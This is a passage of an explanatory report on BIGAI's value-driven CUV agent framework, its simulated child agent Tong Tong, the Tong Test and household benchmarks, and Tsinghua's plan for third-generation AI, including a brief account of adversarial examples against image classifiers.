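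These demonstrations do show learning from few examples, but each comes from a separate program built for one kind of problem. The slogan calls for one system that does all of it. Yixin Zhu and colleagues write that they are pointing to neglected directions and don't offer a finished solution. *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance* (2022) later tried to build all five kinds of knowledge from a small set of basic concepts within a single formal scheme, and worked out some examples in detail.

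### What C, U and V contain

Knowing how the world works doesn't give an agent goals, so BIGAI's CUV framework adds motives and a mechanism that turns them into tasks. *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang, ... Zhu, 2026) formalizes the framework by treating an agent as a point in a three-part space and its life as a path through that space.

U is the set of the agent's skills:

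$$U_t = \{u_{1,\theta_{1,t}},\; u_{2,\theta_{2,t}},\; \dots,\; u_{N,\theta_{N,t}}\}$$

Each skill $u_i$ is a function that takes in a scene and produces an output, such as the names of the objects in it. This function can be an ordinary neural network. The parameters $\theta_{i,t}$ determine how well the agent performs the skill at time $t$, and learning changes them. A skill counts as active once its accuracy passes a threshold, so an agent may have very few active skills out of a huge number of possible ones. Better skills also give the agent a better understanding of the scene. For example, a more skilled agent sees that the stove is heating the pot, while a less skilled one sees only a stove and a pot.

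V is the set of the agent's value functions. Each dimension of V stands for a need or concern, such as health, wealth, comfort or responsibility. C, the cognitive architecture, chooses among the values and skills, interprets the scene and makes plans.

The meaning of U has changed. *Dark, Beyond Deep* used it for utility, which it described as subjective, and used "value" for something measurable and more objective, such as a price. In BIGAI's brochure, V is instead what the agent subjectively cares about, and U represents the states and laws of the physical world and of society. For He and colleagues, U is the set of skills, and in his interview with 晓静, Zhu called it a "capability or potential function". Defining U as skills is compatible with the brochure's definition, since a skill such as seeing that the stove heats the pot contains knowledge of how the world works. V now has the subjective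 meaning that utility had in the earlier paper.

The Chinese term for U, 势能函数, means "potential energy function", and U is a common symbol for potential energy in physics. The term may come from the fields of attraction around food trucks, though He and colleagues apply it to any skill, including image recognition.

BIGAI calls U and V a dual system. U covers what is there, what causes what and what the agent can do about it, while V covers what is worth doing. A robot with only U might predict that an untended pot will boil over and be able to turn off the stove, but it would have no reason to.

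### From a scene to a task

He and his colleagues describe a cycle that starts with a need and ends with an action. Their example is a hungry agent in a kitchen.

1. The agent selects the values that matter at the moment. The formula is $V_{\text{select}}(V;\theta_{\text{agent}})$, where $\theta_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's profile, including inborn preferences and the norms of its culture. The hungry agent selects nourishment, while an extremely diligent one might put work before comfort.
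2. It selects skills that serve those values in the scene $x$: $U_{\text{select}}(U, V_{\text{select}}, x;\theta_{U_{\text{select}}})$. In the kitchen, these might be recognizing food, reading a recipe and moving about.
3. It uses these skills to draw up a parse graph, a network of the things in the scene and their relations, such as "the pot is on the stove". This is $PG_{\text{Gen}}(x, U_{\text{select}};\theta_{PG})$.
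4. It imagines one or more target parse graphs, which describe future scenes that would raise the selected values. In one, there is a cooked meal on the table. In another, the agent has heated up leftovers.
5. The way from the current graph to a target graph is the task. The agent looks for a sequence of actions that leads there and adjusts it if, say, an ingredient is missing.
6. It acts, observes the result and adjusts its skills, its plans and its way of selecting values.

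The agent derives a task, such as cooking, from the difference between the scene it perceives and one it values more, so nobody has to ask it to do the task. BIGAI calls such a task self-generated.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, put an agent in a kitchen with a sandwich on the counter, spilled milk on the floor and an old man who can't reach a cup on a high shelf. The agent has three values: satiety, cleanliness and helping others. It imagines three target scenes and estimates how much each would raise or lower each value. Its score for a scene is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the weight $w$ that the agent gives to that value:

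$$S = w_{\text{satiety}}\,\Delta_{\text{satiety}} + w_{\text{clean}}\,\Delta_{\text{clean}} + w_{\text{help}}\,\Delta_{\text{help}}$$

| Target scene | Satiety | Cleanliness | Helping | Score with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has eaten the sandwich | +6 | −1 | 0 | **3.4** | 1.0 |
| The floor is clean | −1 | +5 | +1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| The man has his cup | −1 | 0 | +7 | 0.8 | **4.0** |

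The agent gives itself the task of eating under the first set of weights and gets the cup under the second, although the room and the agent's skills are the same.

The outcome also depends on U. If the agent can't tell from the man's movements that he wants the cup, it never considers the third scene, and with the second set of weights it wipes the floor. It still gives helping the same weight but doesn't see the opportunity.

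Adding up weighted gains is a simplification, since He and colleagues' selector first picks certain values and sets the others aside. The nine estimates in the table's middle columns are also given in advance, though producing them is the hardest part. He and colleagues call the effect of a scene on the agent's values an "unknown underlying function", which the agent has to learn from experience.

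### Where the values come from

The designers supply the first values. He and colleagues want developers to define "clear values and principles" in advance, because a model that learns from human conversation also picks up the conflicting values of the people who wrote it. After that, the agent's values are supposed to grow through three levels:

- $V_0$ covers the agent itself: health, safety, satiety, pleasure, comfort and cleanliness.
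- $V_+$ covers relations between individuals: recognition, privacy, belonging, reputation, etiquette and responsibility.
- $V_{++}$ covers the group and society: democracy, civilization and the rule of law.

An agent moves up to the next level of values when it has sufficiently satisfied the current one, much as in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. The values at each level lead it to learn new skills. For example, once it cares about its reputation, it has a reason to learn to guess what people think, and its parse graphs begin to include their intentions and feelings.

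He and his colleagues use monkeys to explain why values come before skills. A monkey will never learn to fly because its body doesn't allow it. It could rub sticks together, but it never learns to make fire because it doesn't see why fire would be worth having. In the same way, an agent whose values have stopped growing will stop learning long before it reaches the limits of its abilities. They use the term "stopping problem" for the question of where an agent's development ends, by analogy with the halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will ever finish.

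It is doubtful that people's values follow the order of these levels. Hungry parents feed their children first, and people with little comfort or safety have died for the rule of law. The profile $\theta_{\text{agent}}$ could allow for such cases by giving social values a high priority from the start, but then the agent would no longer have to satisfy its own needs before considering others.

People are also meant to teach the agent its values, as parents do when their children imitate them. He and colleagues don't give a method for this, but *Dark, Beyond Deep* describes two programs that learned preferences by observation. One is the chair program. The other learned to fold clothes from human demonstrations, on the assumption that people prefer the final state of the cloth to the initial one. It learned to rank the states in between by comparing pairs of images, and then planned its own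 folding.

Yixin Zhu and colleagues state that this kind of learning requires people to choose nearly optimally and not to pretend. Even honest choices can be misread. Someone who takes the hard chair may like hard chairs, or may be leaving the soft one for a guest out of courtesy. A program that considers only comfort would wrongly conclude that the courteous person likes hard chairs. So the agent needs to know something about human values before it can learn more of them by watching.

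Experience can mislead the agent too. According to He and colleagues, an agent that keeps receiving higher rewards when it prioritizes health might give health more weight. But rewards also depend on how easy a goal is. Under this rule, an agent that cleans well but comforts people badly would come to give cleanliness more weight. The researchers say the agent must balance stability against flexibility, but they don't say how it should tell a value that deserves more weight from one that is merely easy to satisfy.

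### How this differs from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the developers write a reward function $r(s,a)$, which gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent then looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

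The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. He and his colleagues use the same formula for the last part of their cycle, in which the agent carries out a task it has already set itself.

BIGAI's design adds a second kind of feedback to the usual task reward. The agent earns a task reward for chopping vegetables evenly, for example, while value feedback depends on whether the meal reduced its hunger, improved its health, or used up food it should have saved. An agent that does the task well but gets poor value feedback should then choose different tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers usually choose the task, and their reward function stays the same during training.

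Part of the difference between BIGAI's approach and reinforcement learning is only terminology. A weighted sum of value gains is a reward function, and a reinforcement-learning program that received the scores from the kitchen example as rewards would choose the same tasks. Reinforcement-learning researchers also already train agents on several rewards at once, let them set their own practice goals, and infer reward functions from human behavior. This last method is similar to what the chair program does.

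The word "value" adds to the confusion. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, so it changes whenever the agent's behavior does. *Dark, Beyond Deep* objects that this doesn't reflect what people truly prefer. That is a fair criticism of value in this sense, but reinforcement learning expresses preferences through the reward function, and BIGAI's V corresponds much more closely to that function than to value.

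He and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the special case in which a predetermined reward fixes V. If that is right, the new part of their framework is an agent whose values develop, and which acquires skills because its new values require them. They also describe this part most vaguely. They explain what the higher values are and give examples of how people come to hold them, but they provide no rule by which a machine would add "reputation" to a list that contained only food and safety.

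### Zhu's criteria and the "heart" of a machine

Zhu told 晓静 that a general AI must handle unlimited tasks, generate its own tasks and be driven by values, by which he means that it knows why it is doing something and what it should and should not do. These three criteria closely follow the requirements in *Brain in a Vat*.

In CUV, the last two criteria largely coincide, because the agent generates tasks by looking for ways to raise its values. But "should not" requires a rule that forbids an action however large the gain, and He and colleagues' formulas contain no such rule. In the kitchen illustration, a large enough gain in one value can make up for any loss in another. These formulas alone wouldn't stop an agent from doing something its designers consider wrong, though this doesn't settle the larger question of whether built-in values would make an agent safe.

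Zhu also divides innovation in general AI into five levels: philosophy, mathematical framework, model, algorithm and execution. He thinks industry mostly works on the last two and that real originality has to come from the levels above them. CUV belongs to the second level. This scheme explains why progress in language models impresses him so little, but it doesn't show that he is right. R1-Zero's gains in mathematics, for example, came from a change at the algorithm level.

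Zhu holds that intelligence is subjective and comes from within. In a speech in July 2026, he described it as exploration and creation driven by inner values, not the passive fitting of external data. He calls building such a machine 为机器立心, "giving machines a heart", which is also the title of his 2025 book. The word 心 (*xin*) means both heart and mind, and the phrase echoes the eleventh-century philosopher Zhang Zai, who wrote of establishing a heart for heaven and earth. Zhu told 晓静 that the heart consists of inner goals, value judgments and a structure for understanding other people.

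The essay *为人文赋理* ("Making Mathematical Models for the Humanities", 2024) connects the heart to two Chinese traditions. It matches the agent's values to *liangzhi*, the moral knowledge that the philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) thought everyone has from birth, and the agent's cognitive architecture to the "heart" of Chan (Zen) Buddhism. The essay also proposes that AI researchers, in return, put Chinese philosophy into mathematical form, which governments could use to guide society.

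BIGAI's brochure uses another pair of terms from the same tradition, calling V the heart and U 理 (*li*), the principle or pattern in things. It says the heart should drive the principle. It also describes Chinese ethics as reasoning from oneself to others, and as closer than other traditions to the final ethics of human civilization. The brochure gives no evidence for that ranking, and the CUV formulas don't depend on it.

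One borrowed idea does have a counterpart in the design. In a 2025 feature in *Science* sponsored by BIGAI and Peking University (reprinted in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, 2025), Zhu cites Wang's school for the view that the reality we see depends on how our minds perceive it. He concludes that a machine needs top-down processes, which work from what it already knows and wants to what it sees. In CUV, two agents in the same kitchen may form different parse graphs because their values lead them to use different skills.

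In other respects, the design doesn't follow Wang. He taught that people are born with moral knowledge, whereas BIGAI's agent starts by valuing its own comfort and comes to care about others later. He also famously taught that heart and principle are one, but BIGAI represents them as two systems. BIGAI could answer that they are two sides of a whole, as its brochure describes them. Chinese philosophy gives Zhu a reason to put values first, but an engineer who had never read Wang could have written the same formulas for computing them.

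### What a programmer could build from it

The article by He and colleagues contains no experiments. A programmer working only from the article could build some parts of the agent but would have to invent the others. BIGAI's prototype, Tong Tong, may contain solutions that the article doesn't describe.

| Part | What He and colleagues specify | What a programmer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Skills (U) | Trainable functions, such as neural networks | Very little; the methods exist |
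| Current parse graph | An object detector, a graph neural network and a training objective | Labeled parse graphs |
| Carrying out a task | The standard objective of reinforcement learning | A reward for each task |
| Target parse graph | Inputs and outputs, and the suggestion of a neural network | Training data and an objective |
| Value selection | Inputs and outputs | A rule for weighing values |
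| Effect of a scene on values | An unknown function of the parse graph | A way to measure the effect |
| New values | Three levels, with examples | The whole mechanism |

The article's formulas are incomplete. The value selector takes the set of values and the agent's profile as inputs, but not the scene or the state of the agent's body. Elsewhere in the article, the agent selects nourishment because it is hungry, so a programmer would have to find a way to supply its hunger to the selector. The cognitive architecture also includes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, but the article gives no formula for it.

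He and colleagues define what a complete agent would be. It is cognitively complete for a scene if, for every parse graph a person could reasonably form of that scene, some setting of its parameters would let it form the same graph. It is task-complete if it can find all the target graphs that would raise its values, and a path to the one it wants. These definitions set a goal but don't show how to reach it. The right parameters may exist even if no training method can find them, and even a kitchen has far too many possible futures for an agent to check them all.

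Most of the mathematics in the article concerns how the agent develops over time, in the equation

$$\frac{d(C,U,V)}{dt} = \mathrm{Evo}(C,U,V,t)$$

This means only that the agent's rate of change depends on its present state and the time. How it changes depends entirely on the function Evo, which He and colleagues illustrate with standard examples from mathematics, not with a rule for how a real agent learns. In the simplest example, Evo multiplies the agent's parameters by a symmetric matrix, and the agent settles into a stable state if all the matrix's eigenvalues are negative. The mathematics is correct, but every parameter then shrinks to zero, which, taken literally, leaves the agent with no skills or values. The example makes sense only if the parameters measure the agent's distance from some final state, which He and colleagues don't specify.

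The most concrete part of the design raises a problem for the slogan. To produce parse graphs, He and colleagues propose training the object detector and the graph network on "large-scale labeled datasets" so that both can cope with new scenes. Each training example for parse graphs would consist of a scene, the skills somebody used to interpret it, and that person's own parse graph. Such examples are much harder to collect than text from the internet. An agent trained this way might then learn new tasks from very few examples, as the crow does, but its developers would first have needed big data to train it.

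## What has BIGAI built, and how does it measure progress?

BIGAI's attempt to build a value-driven agent is Tong Tong, a simulated girl in a three-dimensional virtual world. Her name comes from 通 (*tong*), the first character of the Chinese word for "general", and BIGAI calls her the world's first general intelligent agent. At her first public showing in early 2024, Tong Tong could straighten a crooked picture, fetching a stool if the frame hung too high, and could find a towel and wipe up spilled milk. She could do both without human help, according to the South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*.

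The CUV framework is meant to produce self-generated tasks like these. But a video-game character scripted to fetch a towel whenever there is milk on the floor could behave the same way. Observers can distinguish self-generated tasks from scripted ones only by changing the scene in ways the programmers did not foresee.

In the CGTN interview that Geopolitechs transcribed, Zhu said BIGAI enlarged Tong Tong's world in stages. The first was a tabletop with toys, which the agent learned to pick up, move and stack. BIGAI then added a room, where the agent learned to walk, dance and turn somersaults. The next stage was a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine, simulated parents and grandparents, and later a younger brother, Tian Tian. About a year and a half before the interview, BIGAI added a kindergarten and a neighborhood. The latest stage is a simulated town, where one task is to find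 out who is responsible for a stray cat by going back and forth among different people.

BIGAI released version 3.0 of its agent Tong Tong on March 29, 2026, at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. The journalist He Liang (2026) described the changes in *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* ("Version 3.0 of the general intelligent agent Tong Tong makes its debut"), for *Science and Technology Daily*. The agent now looks for things to learn. Its main learning process sends tasks to separate modules, and the agent can then search online, read books and watch videos. In conversation, it is supposed to keep to the same values over many turns and steer the discussion to suit its personality. He Liang gives no figure for how much the agent reads or watches, which matters because the program's slogan is "small data, big task".

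Version 3.0 also displays its reasoning. Wu Yu, a BIGAI engineer, claims that this fundamentally avoids the hallucinations and contradictions common in large models. Displaying the steps makes mistakes easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

### The software underneath

BIGAI has published the code for its simulator, TongSim, so outsiders can examine it. Sun, Wu and colleagues built it on Unreal Engine 5.6, software for making video games, and describe it in *TongSIM* (2025). The simulator has 115 indoor scenes, from modern apartments to medieval castles. Professional designers laid out the first ones by hand. A program then took those rooms apart, recombined them at the door frames and swapped some of the furniture, and the designers discarded implausible results. The outdoor area is one continuous city with homes, schools, hospitals, shops and traffic.

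The simulator has thousands of objects and 28 kinds of interaction. An appliance works only if it is switched on and connected to power, so nothing happens when an agent presses the button on an unplugged fan. Researchers control an agent through a Python program, which receives camera images and other data and sends back commands, such as to walk to an object or pick it up. Fixed rules and language models control the background characters.

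BIGAI has disclosed much less about the operating system TongOS and the programming language TongPL. In its brochure, BIGAI describes TongOS as software that manages an agent's perception, learning, decisions and teamwork, using intentions, values and tasks as basic concepts. TongOS divides the computation among the device, nearby servers and the cloud. TongPL is for building the agents. It follows the division into abilities and values and is supposed to let an agent discover tasks and break them into smaller ones. The brochure has no code or specification for either, so readers can't tell from it whether TongPL is a full language or a set of tools for configuring agents.

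"Tong Brain" (通脑), which BIGAI presented at the same forum as version 3.0, is meant to carry this design over to robots. One part handles memory of the surroundings, reasoning and decisions based on the robot's values, and the other controls its movements. On March 6, 2026, BIGAI unveiled OmniXtreme, a single control program that lets its humanoid robots do backflips and martial-arts kicks, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). A backflip is evidence of good balance and control, but it provides little evidence of whether a robot can choose its own tasks.

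BIGAI also reports trial applications in more than 20 industries. For example, it reports 95% accuracy for a system that monitors patients' health and safety at a Beijing hospital, and 40% more efficient lesson preparation in over 100 schools. The brochure doesn't explain how BIGAI measured these figures or how much of Tong Tong's design the products use. In July 2026, 晓静 wrote that Tong Tong had not yet shown that it could support a business.

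### The Tong Test

BIGAI researchers proposed their own measure of progress because they think the usual ones cannot detect general intelligence. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) object that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, gives only a pass or a fail. The result depends on how perceptive the judge is, chatbots have passed with tricks, and the test involves only language. A fixed set of questions gives a score, but it covers a narrow range of problems, and developers can tune their systems to it.

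The Tong Test instead puts an agent in a simulated world with physical objects and other characters. Peng and colleagues define a task $T$ as a change from one set of states of that world to another:

$$T = (\phi_{\text{initial}},\, \phi_{\text{target}}), \qquad \phi = \{\, s \mid f_i(s) = t_i,\; i = 1, \dots, k \,\}$$

Here $s$ is a complete state of the world, each $f_i$ measures one feature of it, and $t_i$ is the required value of that feature. If the task is to fill a cup, the initial set contains every state in which the cup is empty, and the target set contains every state in which it is full, regardless of where the chairs are. The features can also describe what a character believes, so telling someone where the cup is counts as a task.

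A computer can generate an unlimited number of these tasks by choosing new combinations of objects, positions, beliefs and actions, then building the scene. Peng and colleagues want every test to use new scenes so that developers can't prepare for particular ones.

The test covers five abilities (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning) and a sixth dimension, values. Each dimension has five levels. The ability levels draw on infant developmental milestones, expert judgment and the way AI has developed. The value levels run from survival through emotional and social needs to the good of the group. (The later mathematical version of CUV has three value levels.) The agent gets six scores, each the highest level at which it completed a task in that dimension.

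Cleaning a table, for example, requires level 2 in vision, 3 in motor skills, 3 in cognition and reasoning, and 2 in values. An agent that could do this but nothing harder would be rated at those four levels. If it failed, the examiners would need further tasks to find out why, since it might have overlooked a plate, dropped it or seen no reason to clear it away.

To test an agent's values, the examiners give it no instructions. They might place a cup dangerously near the edge of a table and see whether the agent moves it. Peng and colleagues would take moving the cup as a sign that the agent values safety. But the agent might instead value tidiness, or have been trained on scenes with cups near edges, and an agent that does nothing may not have noticed the cup. Examiners could separate these explanations by varying the test, for example with an unbreakable cup or one that is out of place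 but safe.

The test still improves on a fixed list of questions, because memorizing answers to old scenes wouldn't help much. But it is closer to an ordinary test than the promise of infinite tasks suggests, since Peng and colleagues accept that examiners can try only a finite number of them. Even one scene for each combination of levels would take $5^6 = 15{,}625$ scenes. They also plan to supply built-in programs for any ability an agent lacks, so that agent's result would partly depend on BIGAI's own software. Their article is a proposal and reports no scores.

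### One household task, from instruction to score

In September 2025, BIGAI published scores for 17 models from other developers. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that process both text and images by having them control a virtual person in eight kinds of task drawn from early childhood.

In one example, the model has three minutes to prepare a dining table for three people. It receives left, front and right camera views and a list of the names, colors, types and positions of the objects in the scene. It outputs a line of reasoning and a command. The first command is to walk to the table. The model then receives a new view, identifies three teacups in disorder and picks one up. This continues until the model reports that the table is ready or time runs out.

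An automatic system or human experts score the final arrangement out of 100 for how sensible and neat it is. The model's declaration doesn't affect this score. Other tasks have more objective scores. The score for tidying a room is the percentage of misplaced items that end up in the right place, so a model that puts away two out of ten gets 20.

| Task | What earns points | Best score out of 100 | Best model |
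|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | Correct answers | 69.06 | GPT-5 |
| Counting objects | Correct answers | 54.00 | o3 |
| Setting tables | Sensible and neat arrangement | 28.68 | GPT-5 |
| Tidying rooms | Share of items stored correctly | 23.22 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Building blocks | Similarity to the target shape | 12.50 | Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro |
| Packing a suitcase | Points for suitable items | 12.38 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
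| Jigsaw puzzles | Pieces in the right position | 8.00 | Grok 3 |
| Finding out what buttons do | Correct answers | 5.00 | Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score, 24.53. The models did best on tasks that only required them to look and answer, and worst on tasks that required them to manipulate objects or experiment with them. This supports BIGAI's view, at least for 2025 models, that skill with language doesn't automatically carry over to household tasks.

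The test doesn't show how far the models were from a child's ability, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues assumed that people could solve the tasks and tested neither children nor adults. They also gave the models no separate memory or tools, to measure what each could do by itself. That is a fair aim, but developers normally supply both when they build an agent, so the scores probably understate what a complete agent could do at the time.

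These tasks hardly test values, the part of the Tong Test that most distinguishes it from other tests. The model gets no instructions in two of the six versions of the tidying task, but it does in all seven other tasks. Even in those two versions, the score depends on how many items end up in the right place, with no separate credit for starting unasked.

Sun and colleagues add a harder social test, in which the agent must seat a group of simulated guests. It has to ask them about their preferences, explore the room and find an arrangement that suits as many as possible. The test has 7,000 such problems, which draw on 59 characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best, with an average of 47.8. It scored 40.6 on preferences that depended on the room, but 85.7 on conflicts between guests. These results are hard to reconcile with the July 2026 statement by Zhu, a co-author of the study, that all large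 models fail completely at social intelligence.

People took part in two of the simulator's other tests. In one, the task was to find and clear up paper balls scattered through several rooms. People succeeded every time, while an agent that Sun and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 60% of the time. The agent got stuck among the furniture and had trouble finding its way between rooms. In the other test, a four-legged robot had to cross a crowd of 30 pedestrians. It scored 92.7 out of 100 with a person at the controls and 43.1 with the better of two conventional planning programs.

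Tong Tong appears in none of these results, although the researchers had the simulator, tasks and scoring system to test it. BIGAI may have had a good reason to leave it out, since Tong Tong learned in similar simulated homes and would have had an advantage. But without its scores, nobody can use these results to compare it with the language models BIGAI wants to surpass.

### Is Tong Tong as capable as a five-year-old?

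In early 2024, BIGAI put Tong Tong's behavior and abilities at the level of a child of three or four. The abstract of Zhu's 2025 talk at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, titled *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, gives the same age and attributes it to the Tong Test. By BIGAI's account, Tong Tong's mental age rose to five or six with version 3.0, an increase of about two years in two years.

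It isn't clear what the latest figure covers. BIGAI claims in its brochure, without qualification, that Tong Tong has the intelligence of a five- or six-year-old, while 晓静 reports that some of Tong Tong's cognitive and behavioral abilities have reached that level by the team's own measure. The second claim is much weaker, because a system can match a child in some abilities and be far below one in others. Six separate scores would show how uneven Tong Tong's abilities are, but the brochure gives a single age.

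BIGAI also doesn't explain how it arrived at the age. The brochure mentions "a large number of comparative tests" but not which tasks they contained, how many children took part, how old they were or what anyone scored. Assigning an age level requires this information, because if most four-year-olds can also do a task, passing it doesn't show the ability of a five-year-old.

In 2026, researchers from BIGAI and Peking University published a framework in the Chinese journal *心理科学* ("Psychological Science") that rates agents against children's ages, and reported that large models were well behind human children. The framework starts with general abilities, then moves to specialized training and use in real workplaces. BIGAI's public test website, the *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, also lists the top five models on household tasks. These publications make BIGAI's standards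 clearer, but they concern the test and other developers' models, so BIGAI's own statement is still the only evidence for Tong Tong's age.

"AI gets a mind of its own", a March 2025 feature in *Science*, doesn't supply the missing evidence. It gives no test results, and its remark that Tong Tong "looks to be about 3 to 4 years old" describes the character's appearance. BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute sponsored the feature, and it shouldn't count as a research paper or as independent reporting by the journal. BIGAI's brochure lists it next to an article in *The Guardian* without mentioning the sponsorship.

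No outside laboratory appears to have reproduced the age claim or tested Tong Tong against current language-model agents on the same tasks. Outsiders have made similar comparisons for other systems. In *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*, Liu, Wu and colleagues tested models and five-year-olds on early-childhood problems. The children got 96% right. The best model that the researchers had trained further for these problems, with seven billion parameters, got 52.01%. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure the cognitive age of agents built on models that handle both images and text. Such work supports BIGAI's criticism of language models but does not show that its own agent does better.

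An outside test would now be fairly easy to organize. TongSim is public, and in May 2026 Beijing's market regulator issued a city standard for testing the visual-cognitive ability of general AI in the home, which took effect on September 1. If BIGAI gave an outside group access to Tong Tong, the group could test it on the same unfamiliar scenes as children of known ages and several current agents with memory and tools.

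### Peer-reviewed results

BIGAI's strongest published evidence for learning from small data comes from a separate program that solves puzzles. Zhang, Jia and colleagues describe it in *Human-level few-shot concept induction through minimax entropy learning* (*Science Advances*, 2024). They tested it on three kinds of problem from intelligence tests: grids of shapes with the last picture missing, number puzzles, and sets of four pictures in which one doesn't belong.

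The program has no training set of solved puzzles. It starts afresh with each one and learns the rule from the examples in it. In a grid, these are the two complete rows. First it fits several types of possible rule to these rows, such as "each shape is one size larger than the last". Then it keeps the rules that fit well and gives each a weight. Together they assign a probability to any possible row $x$:

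$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left[-\sum_j \lambda_j H_j(x)\right]$$

Here $H_j(x)$ is the mismatch between the row and rule $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the weight of that rule, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The program tries each suggested answer in the unfinished row and picks the one that makes the row most probable.

The new program solved 97.6% of the grids, 81.9% of the number puzzles and 98.2% of the odd-one-out problems. It did better on the grids than most of the study's 600 human participants. Conventional neural networks trained on thousands of solved examples varied widely on the grids, where one solved 29% and another 86%. They solved only about 20% of the number puzzles. They also did much worse when their training puzzles were easier or harder than those in the test, a problem the new program avoids because it learns from each puzzle separately.

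Choosing among the rules was the most important step. When the program fitted the rules but chose and weighted them at random, it solved 24.2% of the grids. Choosing them properly raised this to 89.3%, and weighting them properly accounted for the remaining improvement.

The researchers also gave the program a lot of knowledge in advance. Ready-made software identified the shapes and their properties, and for the number puzzles the program received the numbers directly. The researchers chose the types of rule for each kind of puzzle, such as arithmetic expressions of a certain length. Zhang, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that these mostly simple rules can't capture complicated physical or social situations. The program therefore supports the "small data" half of BIGAI's slogan only on small tasks. The comparison also left out the large language models that now compete with BIGAI's approach.

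Learning from a few photographs proved much harder. *Bongard-OpenWorld* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, ICLR 2024) tests whether a solver can work out a concept from a few real-world images that share it and a few that don't. People got 91% right, while the best system got 64%. The researchers also designed a method that combined language and vision models with logical reasoning to imitate how people solve such problems, but it didn't close the gap either.

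## What is Tsinghua's third-generation AI?

Zhang Bo's plan for third-generation AI would combine symbolic AI, which uses rules, with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data. His group at Tsinghua University wants systems whose decisions people can understand and that are not easily misled by small disturbances.

Zhang presented the plan in May 2019, when Tsinghua opened a center for basic AI theory, according to Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019). Its director was Zhu Jun, a machine-learning researcher (not to be confused with BIGAI's Song-Chun Zhu). *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2020), a review in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the plan. An English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, followed in 2023.

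The announcement and the Chinese review predate ChatGPT, and their main targets were programs that recognize images.

### Three generations and four ingredients

Zhang and colleagues define each generation of AI by what its developers put into it. The first, symbolic AI, used knowledge, algorithms and compute. The second, deep learning, used data, algorithms and compute. The third is meant to use all four.

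| | Deep Blue (chess, 1997) | AlphaGo (Go, 2016) and its successor AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | First: symbolic AI | Second: deep learning |
| Knowledge | Rules of play drawn from 700,000 master games and many endgames | None beyond the game itself |
| Data | Not counted as an ingredient | On the order of 100 million games that the program played against itself |
| Algorithms | A search that skips moves that can't affect the choice | Tree search, deep learning and reinforcement learning |
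| Compute | 200 million positions a second | 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors |

Symbolic AI is easy to understand because each symbol stands for something and complex expressions are built from simple ones. It can also learn from few examples, since background knowledge rules out most possible explanations in advance. But people have to write that knowledge down, and Zhang and colleagues compare building a usable store of common sense to the Manhattan Project. Deep Blue also played in ideal conditions, because both chess players see the whole board and the rules leave nothing to chance.

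Deep learning needs no such store and can process raw pictures and sound, but nobody can easily tell why a network gave a particular answer.

The four ingredients don't separate the generations very well. Deep Blue drew its knowledge from data on 700,000 games, and AlphaGo's tree search relied on knowledge of the rules of Go. The third generation differs in how knowledge and data are supposed to work together.

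### How a mountain becomes a dog

The review's main example of what is wrong with deep learning is a photograph of the Alps. Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into categories, classified it correctly with 94.39% confidence. The researchers then changed the picture so slightly that people can't see the difference, and the network classified it as a dog with 99.99% confidence.

Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. The method for making this one came from the same laboratory. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found that pictures designed to fool Inception v3 also fooled a related network 48.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for pictures made with an older method. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target system.

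Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the theory of learning from examples. A network receives pairs of an input $x$, such as a photograph, and the right answer $y$. Training looks for the function

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f_\theta \in F}\; \mathbb{E}_D\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

Here $F$ is the set of functions that the network can represent, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that pick out one of them. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong an answer is, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over the data. As the number of examples grows, $f^*$ approaches the true relation between pictures and labels, provided that three assumptions hold:

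1. **Independence:** the choice of loss function and network doesn't depend on the data.
2. **Large samples:** the number of examples grows without limit.
3. **Completeness:** the examples leave nothing out and contain no errors.

Real datasets are finite, have gaps and contain mistakes. With such data, a network that is too simple misses real patterns, and one that is too complex learns chance features of the sample. Developers have to choose a network that suits their data, so the independence assumption fails as well.

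This explains why networks make mistakes, but it doesn't fully explain the dog example. The formula minimizes an average, and ordinary photographs almost never contain noise designed to deceive a particular network. A network could be right about nearly all of them and still fail on altered ones, so more and cleaner ordinary photographs wouldn't necessarily help.

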